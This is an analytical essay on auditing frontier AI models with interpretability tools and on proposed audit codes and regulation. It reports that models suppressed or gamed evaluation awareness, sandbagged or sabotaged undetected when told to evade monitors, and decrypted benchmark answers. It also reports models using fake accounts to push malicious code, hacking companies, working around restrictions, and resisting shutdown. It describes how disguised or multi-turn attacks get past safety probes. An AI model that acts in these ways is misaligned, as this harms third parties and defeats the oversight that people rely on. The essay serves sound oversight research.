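| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, the strongest steering made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave at up to about four fifths of the older model's rate. On research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 had misbehaved over 40 percent of the time, steering restored only a small part of that rate. In the financial test, Sonnet 4.5 seldom mentioned that it might be in a test, and it still never misbehaved. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model really was fairly well aligned. That seems reasonable, although the results would be similar if the steering vectors had done a poor job of suppressing the model's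 awareness of being tested.

An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was much more sensitive. With the awareness suppressed, it sometimes misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. An auditor who measured the method's effect on that version would have had the wrong figure for the model Anthropic released.

### Could the steering itself have caused the misbehaviour?

A large enough change to a model's activations might make it misbehave regardless of what the change represents. To check this, the team also steered with ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The random features reduced the model's talk of tests less than the chosen ones did, and they produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the size of the change alone didn't cause the misbehavior, but the control is less exact for the four vectors made from pairs of prompts, because the team didn't scale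 those to a common size.

Random features can't rule out a subtler problem. A vector might combine test awareness with something else, such as attention to ethics. Suppose that a model's activation has a strength of 1.0 for "this is a test" and 0.5 for "this would be wrong", and that the vector is 0.8 of the first and 0.6 of the second. Subtracting it gives

$$(1.0,\ 0.5) - (0.8,\ 0.6) = (0.2,\ -0.1)$$

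The model's sense of wrongdoing has disappeared along with its awareness of the test, so it might now delete the files even if that awareness had never affected its behaviour. A random feature would probably contain little of either concept, so the control would not reveal this problem.

Anthropic couldn't rule this out, but thought it unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the text that activated the features referred to good or bad conduct. It also suggested that steering might have slightly damaged the model's reasoning. When the steered model deleted the files, it didn't discuss the decision, which was unusual for misbehaviour in such scenarios. The team had excluded garbled replies, but that wouldn't have removed replies that were merely careless.

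The choice of strength may also have introduced error. Google DeepMind's team understood that Anthropic had tuned it only on suppressing awareness. The system card is less specific, describing an ad hoc search for the largest observable effects that didn't badly degrade the model. If misbehaviour was one of those effects, the top figure is probably too high.

The best evidence that the awareness mattered comes from an unsteered model. The team sampled 1,000 replies from the earlier version and measured four of the features. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the features predicted which ones would be misaligned slightly better than chance. So the features seem to play a small part in ordinary behaviour.

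The steering experiment is therefore good evidence that zero was too low, but much weaker evidence for any particular higher figure. Researchers could calibrate the method by trying it on a model with a known difference between tested and untested behaviour. Hua, who worked on a similar project, trained several models for this kind of research to act differently in evaluations.

Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its testers. The steered model mostly complied with harmful instructions and rarely pursued a goal of its own. Recognising a test may simply have cued the model to follow its principles. Even if so, a company that relied on the test would underestimate how often the model might do damage without that cue.

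Researchers can also study this effect without access to a model's internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a honeypot environment that tempts a model to cheat and added one line stating that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The rate for the previous version fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, the full effect of awareness would be larger. A steering vector is useful mainly because lowering a model's suspicion is harder than raising it with a sentence in the prompt.

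### A probe that failed on long prompts

Google DeepMind uses probes for a different purpose, to catch people who ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. The probe reads the model's activations but judges the user's request. Gemini computes those activations anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge every prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on attack prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens. They then tested the probes on attacks hidden in large amounts of code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

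| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Redesigned probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that seem most relevant, and on short prompts it worked about as well as the other probes. On long prompts it missed nearly nine attacks in ten but raised no false alarms, so an operator who watched only false alarms would have thought it was working perfectly.

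The linear probe failed because it averages over the whole prompt. Suppose that each token of an attack scores 5, each ordinary token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. If 300 of a prompt's 1,000 tokens belong to the attack, the average is

$$\frac{300 \times 5 - 700 \times 1}{1{,}000} = 0.8$$

and the probe flags it. If the same 300 tokens are in a prompt of 900,000, the average is almost exactly −1, and the attack gets through. An attention probe reduces this dilution but doesn't remove it, because hundreds of thousands of small weights can still outweigh a few large ones.

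The obvious remedy was to train on long prompts too, but this made training 22 times as expensive. The team instead designed a probe that takes a weighted average within every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. In the example, that score is 5 however long the prompt is. The new probe missed only 3 percent of long attacks, although the team trained it only on short prompts.

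Keeping the highest score creates the opposite problem, because a long prompt has many more tokens that could trigger a false alarm. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, a prompt of 900,000 ordinary tokens will set it off about 59 percent of the time. One version that used only the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but flagged 82 percent of ordinary long prompts.

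Even a false-alarm rate of 1.2 percent is high when attacks are rare. If 100 in every million long prompts were attacks, the redesigned probe would catch 97 of them but also flag about 12,300 innocent prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe for clear cases and a language model for uncertain ones. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8 percent of prompts gave a lower overall error than using the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

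This case is fairly similar to the Dee bridge, where Stephenson relied on an equation fitted to much shorter girders. One reason is that a prompt, like a span, has a measurable length, so the team could test the probe at the lengths users would reach. The team found the failure through that test, and knowing how the probe combines its scores made possible a repair that needed fewer resources than collecting more data. The result therefore gives some support to both the pragmatists and the theorists.

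The comparison with the Tay bridge fails when an opponent looks for the weak point, which the wind could not do. People who want help with an attack will keep rewording their request until something works. The redesigned probe missed 42 percent of attacks that another language model had disguised as part of a story, and 26 percent of those that developed over several turns of a conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, missed 21 and 14 percent respectively. The team says its methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Google has nevertheless put probes based on this work into user-facing versions of Gemini, as one of several safeguards.

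### Written reasoning becomes less informative

Auditors could do without some of these tools if they could rely on a model's written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, drew on 25 expert interviews in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* to describe how oversight could become less effective. Written reasoning is already becoming less useful because, as Lindsey noted, the newest models can solve more problems without it. The investigation of why Gemini resisted shutdown needed only the model's written reasoning, and it would be harder on a model that wrote down less.

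OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same trend within one product line. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

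This makes one of the card's encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Suppose each model misbehaved in 100 tasks, and a monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's because Astra's reasoning revealed less. Astra would then receive half as many flags without behaving any better. Some evidence counts against this explanation. OpenAI's other tests found that Astra was better at staying within its authority, and Forkast, a trade publication, reports that monitors that see only a model's actions work better on Astra than on Sol.

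OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond written reasoning. This makes evidence from a model's activations more valuable, but not more accurate. Auditors may also lose one way to check that evidence, which is to compare a readout about a model's motives with what the model wrote at the time. As models write less, auditors will have less to compare.

### Internal readings in the 2026 system cards

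Models continued to show signs of test awareness during 2026, and these were sometimes visible without special tools. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the model identified the web-search benchmark it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length.

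In April, Anthropic did the same kind of work on Claude Mythos Preview that it had done on Sonnet 4.5. It trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary, lists features with labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Yalvaçer writes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the company again looked for unspoken test awareness and studied whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour.

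By June the company was reporting how often such awareness occurred. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's summary of the Claude Mythos 5 card, internal readings suggested that the model knew it was being graded in about 24 percent of training runs on coding exercises where it could easily cheat the grader. The model almost never wrote this down. The awareness apparently changed how it presented its work but not the code itself.

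The most recent figures come from an automated investigator that examines each audit transcript with interpretability tools. A second model scores the evidence from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the readings connect test awareness to a definite choice. cheema compares the 43 percent for Mythos 5.2 with the figures for earlier models: 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 36 for Opus 5.5.

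These are shares of transcripts that the system flagged, and they can differ greatly from the true shares. If $p$ is the true share, $d$ the fraction of real cases that the system flags and $f$ the fraction of other transcripts that it flags by mistake, then

$$0.43 = d\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so } p = \frac{0.43 - f}{d - f}$$

A system that catches half of the real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would report 43 percent if the true share were 84 percent. One that catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 40 percent would report the same figure if the true share were 6 percent. Without $d$ and $f$, we can't tell from the 43 percent whether most of the audit was unreliable or hardly any of it.

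The rise from 32 to 43 percent is more informative, provided the system's errors stayed about the same, but they may not have. Researchers build a natural language autoencoder from the model under study, so each new model needs a new autoencoder. Without calibrating the four autoencoders, researchers can't easily tell how much of the difference between the figures comes from the models and how much from the autoencoders.

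A dispute over Mythos 5 shows the need for a better measurement. AISI gave the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and with its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models better behaved but disagreed about why. The cause could be better training, or the newer models may be better at recognising a test. More tests of the same kind can't resolve this, because the models would behave well in them under either explanation.

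### What the release decisions rested on

Anthropic has mostly given reasons other than internal readings for its releases. It explained its decision on Sonnet 4.5 by citing tests of what the model could do in areas such as weapons, hacking and AI research, which it used to choose the level of safeguards. The explanation doesn't mention the steering experiment, which appears in a separate assessment of the model's alignment.

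For Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic relied on a comparison with Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new worrying properties. For Opus 5.5, in September, Anthropic referred back to its August risk report, where it gives four reasons for its claim that unnoticed severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The first is its experience with earlier models. Evidence from activations could support the claim through another reason, the alignment assessment, but the argument doesn't depend on that evidence alone. The report also lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

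Evidence from outside the network prompted the one clear change in Anthropic's overall risk rating. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one underlying model with different safeguards. In June, Anthropic rated the risk very low despite evidence from Mythos 5's internals about its reckless actions. It raised the rating only after incidents in cybersecurity tests affected real people, and it gives those incidents as the reason. The earlier rating wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the internal readings concerned particular actions and nobody knew how much weight to give them.

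Boiler inspection followed a similar order of events. The argument from earlier models resembles the inspector's reason for approving the Dee bridge, which was that others like it seemed to work. Opus 5 was a smaller step than the Dee bridge, since it was no more capable than Fable 5 on Anthropic's measure, but later models have been more capable. Engineers who lengthen a girder can use the ratio of the new span to the old to calculate how much sooner it will buckle. Developers can measure how much more capable a new model is, but they have no formula for how much that raises the chance that it behaves well only when it notices a test.

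## What an audit code for frontier models would have to contain

Engineers dealt with part of this problem by writing codes, such as the American boiler code, that specify what an inspector should check and what result is good enough. Safety then depends less on the inspector's judgement or the owner's honesty. Interpretability has no equivalent. The closest existing rules for frontier models are in the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). Companies can choose to follow it as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act.

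The engineering precedents suggest that an audit code would need a stated claim, a minimum score on test models, a rule for when a result expires, independent inspectors who can examine a model's internals, and mandatory failure reports.

### A claim that could turn out to be false

A steamboat inspector could certify that one boiler had held a certain pressure on a certain day. An auditor could make a similarly narrow claim that if this version of the model had a hidden goal like those in the test set, the method would have found it at least nine times in ten. This is a much weaker claim than saying the model is safe, but someone could show that it was wrong.

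Developers get from a narrow claim to a decision about release by writing a safety case, which is an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. The top claim might be that a model is very unlikely to sabotage its developer's work. One supporting claim is that the model behaved well in tests, and another is that it didn't do so merely because it recognised them as tests. Readings of the model's activations could support that last claim. If the readings later prove wrong, anyone with the safety case can see which conclusions depended on them.

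Anthropic has published several arguments of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released it with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a group that evaluates frontier models. A later report covered Claude Opus 4.6, which tended to comply more when it suspected a test. Upstox quotes Anthropic as saying that this tendency wasn't hiding important problems, given its better tests, its "complementary use of interpretability tools" and the model's behaviour in pilot deployments. Interpretability was therefore one of three kinds of evidence for one part of the argument. A reader would need to know how often the tools miss test awareness to judge how much interpretability added.

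The exact wording of a claim can matter a lot. Three days after Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it corrected a passage about red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) to make clear that the red-teaming had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that safety cases for AI alignment differ a lot from those in established safety-critical industries, where engineers use the case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but worry that a hurried team can now have an AI write one that reads well but nobody fully understands. They propose that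 whoever approves a release should have to explain the case, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and list what they don't understand. They worked out such tests for an imaginary robotics company, starting from a safety case by Google DeepMind, but haven't tried them on anyone.

### How many test models a score needs

The claim that an audit finds a fault nine times in ten needs evidence from models with known faults. When behavioural tests find no failures in $n$ trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$. The same limit applies to the rate at which an audit misses faults, but each trial is a whole test model. An auditor whose method finds every planted fault in 30 independent test models can say with 95 percent confidence that it misses no more than about 10 percent. To support a limit of 1 percent, the method would have to find every planted fault in about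 300 models.

| Test models | Highest likely miss rate, after no misses | After one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

An auditor who misses one fault among 30 would have needed 46 models to support the 10 percent limit. The code should fix the number of models in advance so that auditors can't keep adding models until the result looks good enough.

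Current tools are also far from meeting a 10 percent limit. Even the best one in *AuditBench* missed the planted trait in 42 percent of runs.

The code would need a second limit, on false alarms, because a method that flags every model as faulty never misses a fault. Auditors would also have to test the method on harmless models, without knowing which ones were harmless. The same arithmetic applies, so a test that flagged none of 30 harmless models would support a false-alarm limit of about 10 percent.

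### When 300 models count as ten

The bound assumes that every test model is an independent trial. Suppose that a laboratory makes 300 models with ten training recipes, 30 from each. Each recipe may leave its own mark on the activations. If so, a tool will find either all 30 of a recipe's faults or none of them, depending on whether it can detect that mark, and the laboratory has run only ten independent trials. If the tool finds every fault, the result supports a limit of 26 percent rather than 1 percent.

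Usually the models made by one recipe would be similar but not identical in this respect. Statisticians describe the similarity with a number $\rho$, which is 0 if the results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. For groups of $m$ models, the number of independent trials is roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 300 models in groups of 30, a $\rho$ of only 0.1 reduces the effective number to 77, and the limit rises to about 4 percent.

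Interpretability tools have already been much better at finding quirks planted by some methods than by others. An audit code could therefore require several teams to plant different quirks in different base models by different methods, and to report the score for each method separately.

Even then, the bound would apply only to faults like the planted ones. Adding more test models would not solve this problem, because nobody can draw a random sample of the hidden goals that might arise in future frontier models.

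### Combining two methods

An auditor who can't reach 1 percent with one method might try two that each miss 10 percent. Their joint miss rate is 1 percent if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if they always miss the same faults. For anything in between, with $r$ as the correlation between their misses, it is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + r \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09r$$

A moderate correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7 percent, almost four times the rate that multiplication suggests.

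Interpretability tools can fail together for many reasons. Two tools may read the same layer of the network, or both may assume that the model stores a concept along a straight line. They also fail together when the AI agent using them doesn't understand either one's output and so wastes the evidence from both.

Combining two methods may well make an audit better, but to show directly that the pair misses only 1 percent, an auditor would still need about 300 independent test models with no joint misses, as many as for a single method of that quality. Thirty models would show little, because a pair with a joint miss rate of 5 percent would show no joint misses on them about one time in five.

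### Can an audit have a factor of safety?

For some audits, an engineer can calculate a factor of safety. Suppose a probe detects requests for help with cyberattacks and stays within its permitted miss rate on prompts of up to 400,000 tokens. If the service accepts prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, the probe has a factor of safety of 4 for prompt length. It might have no margin against an attacker who rewords the request as a story, so that failure mode needs a separate measurement.

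A safety factor is harder to calculate for audits that look for hidden goals. A rope's safety factor is its breaking load divided by the largest load it is expected to carry. Researchers can find the equivalent of the breaking load by training test models to conceal a goal more and more thoroughly until the audit fails. But they don't know how well a real model would conceal a goal that arose by accident, so they have no equivalent of the expected load.

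Regulators could also use a cruder margin. If they want a miss rate below 10 percent, they could require auditors to demonstrate 2 percent on test models, which takes about 150 independent models instead of 30. That factor of 5 would cover real faults that are up to five times as likely to escape as planted ones. It wouldn't help with a fault that the tool can't detect at all, much as extra strength did little for the Tacoma Narrows deck. For now, any factor would be a guess, because auditors have no record of real hidden goals to base it on.

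The Code of Practice requires companies to include a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that miss some of its capabilities, and people who get around the safeguards. It must be appropriate, but the Code gives no number or formula for it. A company could satisfy the requirement with a sensible paragraph, though most interpretability results now come with less than that.

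### When a result expires

The steamboat inspectors' certificates lasted a year, but a frontier model may change several times in that period. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that each certificate name the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers. A material change would automatically downgrade the certificate until somebody reviewed it. They acknowledge that experts haven't agreed on which changes are material.

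The EU already has a version of this rule. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online, requires a company to state the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. If the company deliberately changes a model enough to undermine that argument, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must usually send an updated report at least every six months.

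An exemption covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible differences, and the company must have no reason to expect materially greater risk. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but two models with the same capability scores can store a concept differently, so qualifying for the exemption is weak evidence that a probe built for the earlier model still works on the new one.

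An interpretability code could add a more direct check by requiring auditors to plant faults in copies of the new model and measure the miss rate again each time the weights changed materially. Repeating the full test for every release would be a lot of work, and developers might reasonably ask for a smaller one after a small update.

### Inspectors and what they may see

Under the 1838 steamboat law, inspectors depended on fees from the owners of the boats they inspected. An AI company that chooses and pays its own auditor creates a similar conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and payment eventually to come from someone other than the audited company. In other fields, a common test of independence is whether one client supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. A firm whose only clients were five frontier developers paying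 equal fees would get 20 percent from each, so specialist auditors would struggle to pass.

Their proposal has four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks, relies mostly on questioning the model, and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The second takes months and includes some study of the model's internals, for example to check whether it is deliberately underperforming. At the third level, auditors would have full access for years, at several million dollars a year, and would do "comprehensive interpretability research on models". In January 2026 they expected that level to be achievable in early 2027 at best, and only with heavy investment. The highest level adds several teams with "no shared dependencies", which is roughly what the calculation for two methods requires.

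The EU's Code gives evaluators access to activations "as appropriate" and suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Companies must normally bring in independent outside evaluators, but they can skip this if the model qualifies as similarly safe or if a proper search finds nobody qualified. If the search finds nobody, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty.

An inspector needs more than access to be effective. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) points out that an audit only produces information, and other people have to act on it.

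### Reporting failures

The Code also has deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. A company has two days if its model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company must also analyse the root cause and report related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses.

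The deadlines run from the moment the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so they don't penalise slow detection. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. A false tip may not count as a serious incident under the Code, but even if it did, the deadline would have run only from when Anthropic noticed.

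Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes remedies that include a new classifier, which blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Automated monitors also searched transcripts of recent evaluations. They found models taking advantage of badly configured environments, but no case in which this compromised an outside system. A reader also needs the monitors' miss rate to judge how reassuring this search is.

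The most valuable report under an interpretability code would describe a fault that somebody found after a clean audit. Companies already have to update their reports to the AI Office when they learn that a risk assessment was materially inaccurate, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to deal with the risk. Auditors at another company might therefore go on using a tool that had failed. The Comet inquiry, by contrast, published its measurements, so other aircraft makers could learn from them.

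### Brunel's objection

Isambard Kingdom Brunel would probably have opposed any audit code. After the Dee bridge collapsed, the Royal Commission asked his opinion on rules for iron bridges. He replied that setting such rules would be "recording and registering as law the prejudices or errors of today". He thought even leading engineers would lack the time to keep fighting a bad rule, and incompetent ones could make the grossest blunders and escape blame because they had followed it.

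Brunel's example was cast iron, which engineers considered treacherous. He suggested that a new process might make it more reliable than wrought iron, and that nobody would develop that process if the rules had already settled which iron to use. Nobody did develop it, and steel eventually replaced both kinds of iron. This outcome is consistent with Brunel's point that no commission could predict such developments.

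The recent history of interpretability gives his argument some support. A committee that met in early 2024 might well have required sparse autoencoders, which many researchers then considered the most promising tool. Within about a year, simple probes beat them at several tasks. Auditors would have had to keep using the worse tool, and a company with a clean reading could have said it had obeyed the rules.

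A code can avoid much of this by specifying the result instead of the method. The steamboat proof test showed whether a boiler held its pressure, regardless of who had designed it. If a code similarly set a maximum miss rate on secret test models, auditors could switch to any tool that did better. The Code partly takes this approach by recognising alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

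But a required score can entrench today's errors too. The test models reflect what their makers think a hidden fault looks like, and developers will tune their tools to find those faults. An independent body would have to keep the models secret and replace them regularly.

The other standard reply is to revise the code on a schedule, as American engineers did when they gradually lowered the boiler code's safety factor. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years may be too long for interpretability, since sparse autoencoders went from a favoured method to a disappointing one in less time.

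Brunel also thought rules were unnecessary because competition and public opinion already tested engineers' work severely. That is plausible for bridges, whose failures are public, but customers can't tell when an auditor has missed a model's hidden goal. His objection is therefore good against a code that prescribes tools, but much weaker against one that makes auditors prove how often they are wrong.

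### What the law requires in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

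The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such incidents.

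The United States has proposals but no comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations and block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. As introduced in July, it would have required developers to report critical safety incidents and independent verifiers to check the largest companies' safety practices, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

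The White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Yet in June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected to an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules because the blueprint's main requirements, including third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. Developers may therefore have to hire auditors before anyone has agreed on how to audit a model.

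None of the rules now in force requires interpretability or sets a score for it. The EU's Code comes closest, since it addresses access to activations and mentions planted-behaviour models as one possible way to evaluate a model. It calls for "large enough sample sizes" but gives no number. Under the American bills, the role of interpretability would depend largely on which evaluations the new regulator chose. Brundage and colleagues include interpretability research in their third level of assurance but set no minimum score.

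Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims, which a regulator could use as a starting point. The regulator would also have to pay for many more test models than the 56 in *AuditBench*, which were all built from one open model. Even if a tool found every trait in those 56, that would not be enough to show that its miss rate is below about 5 percent.
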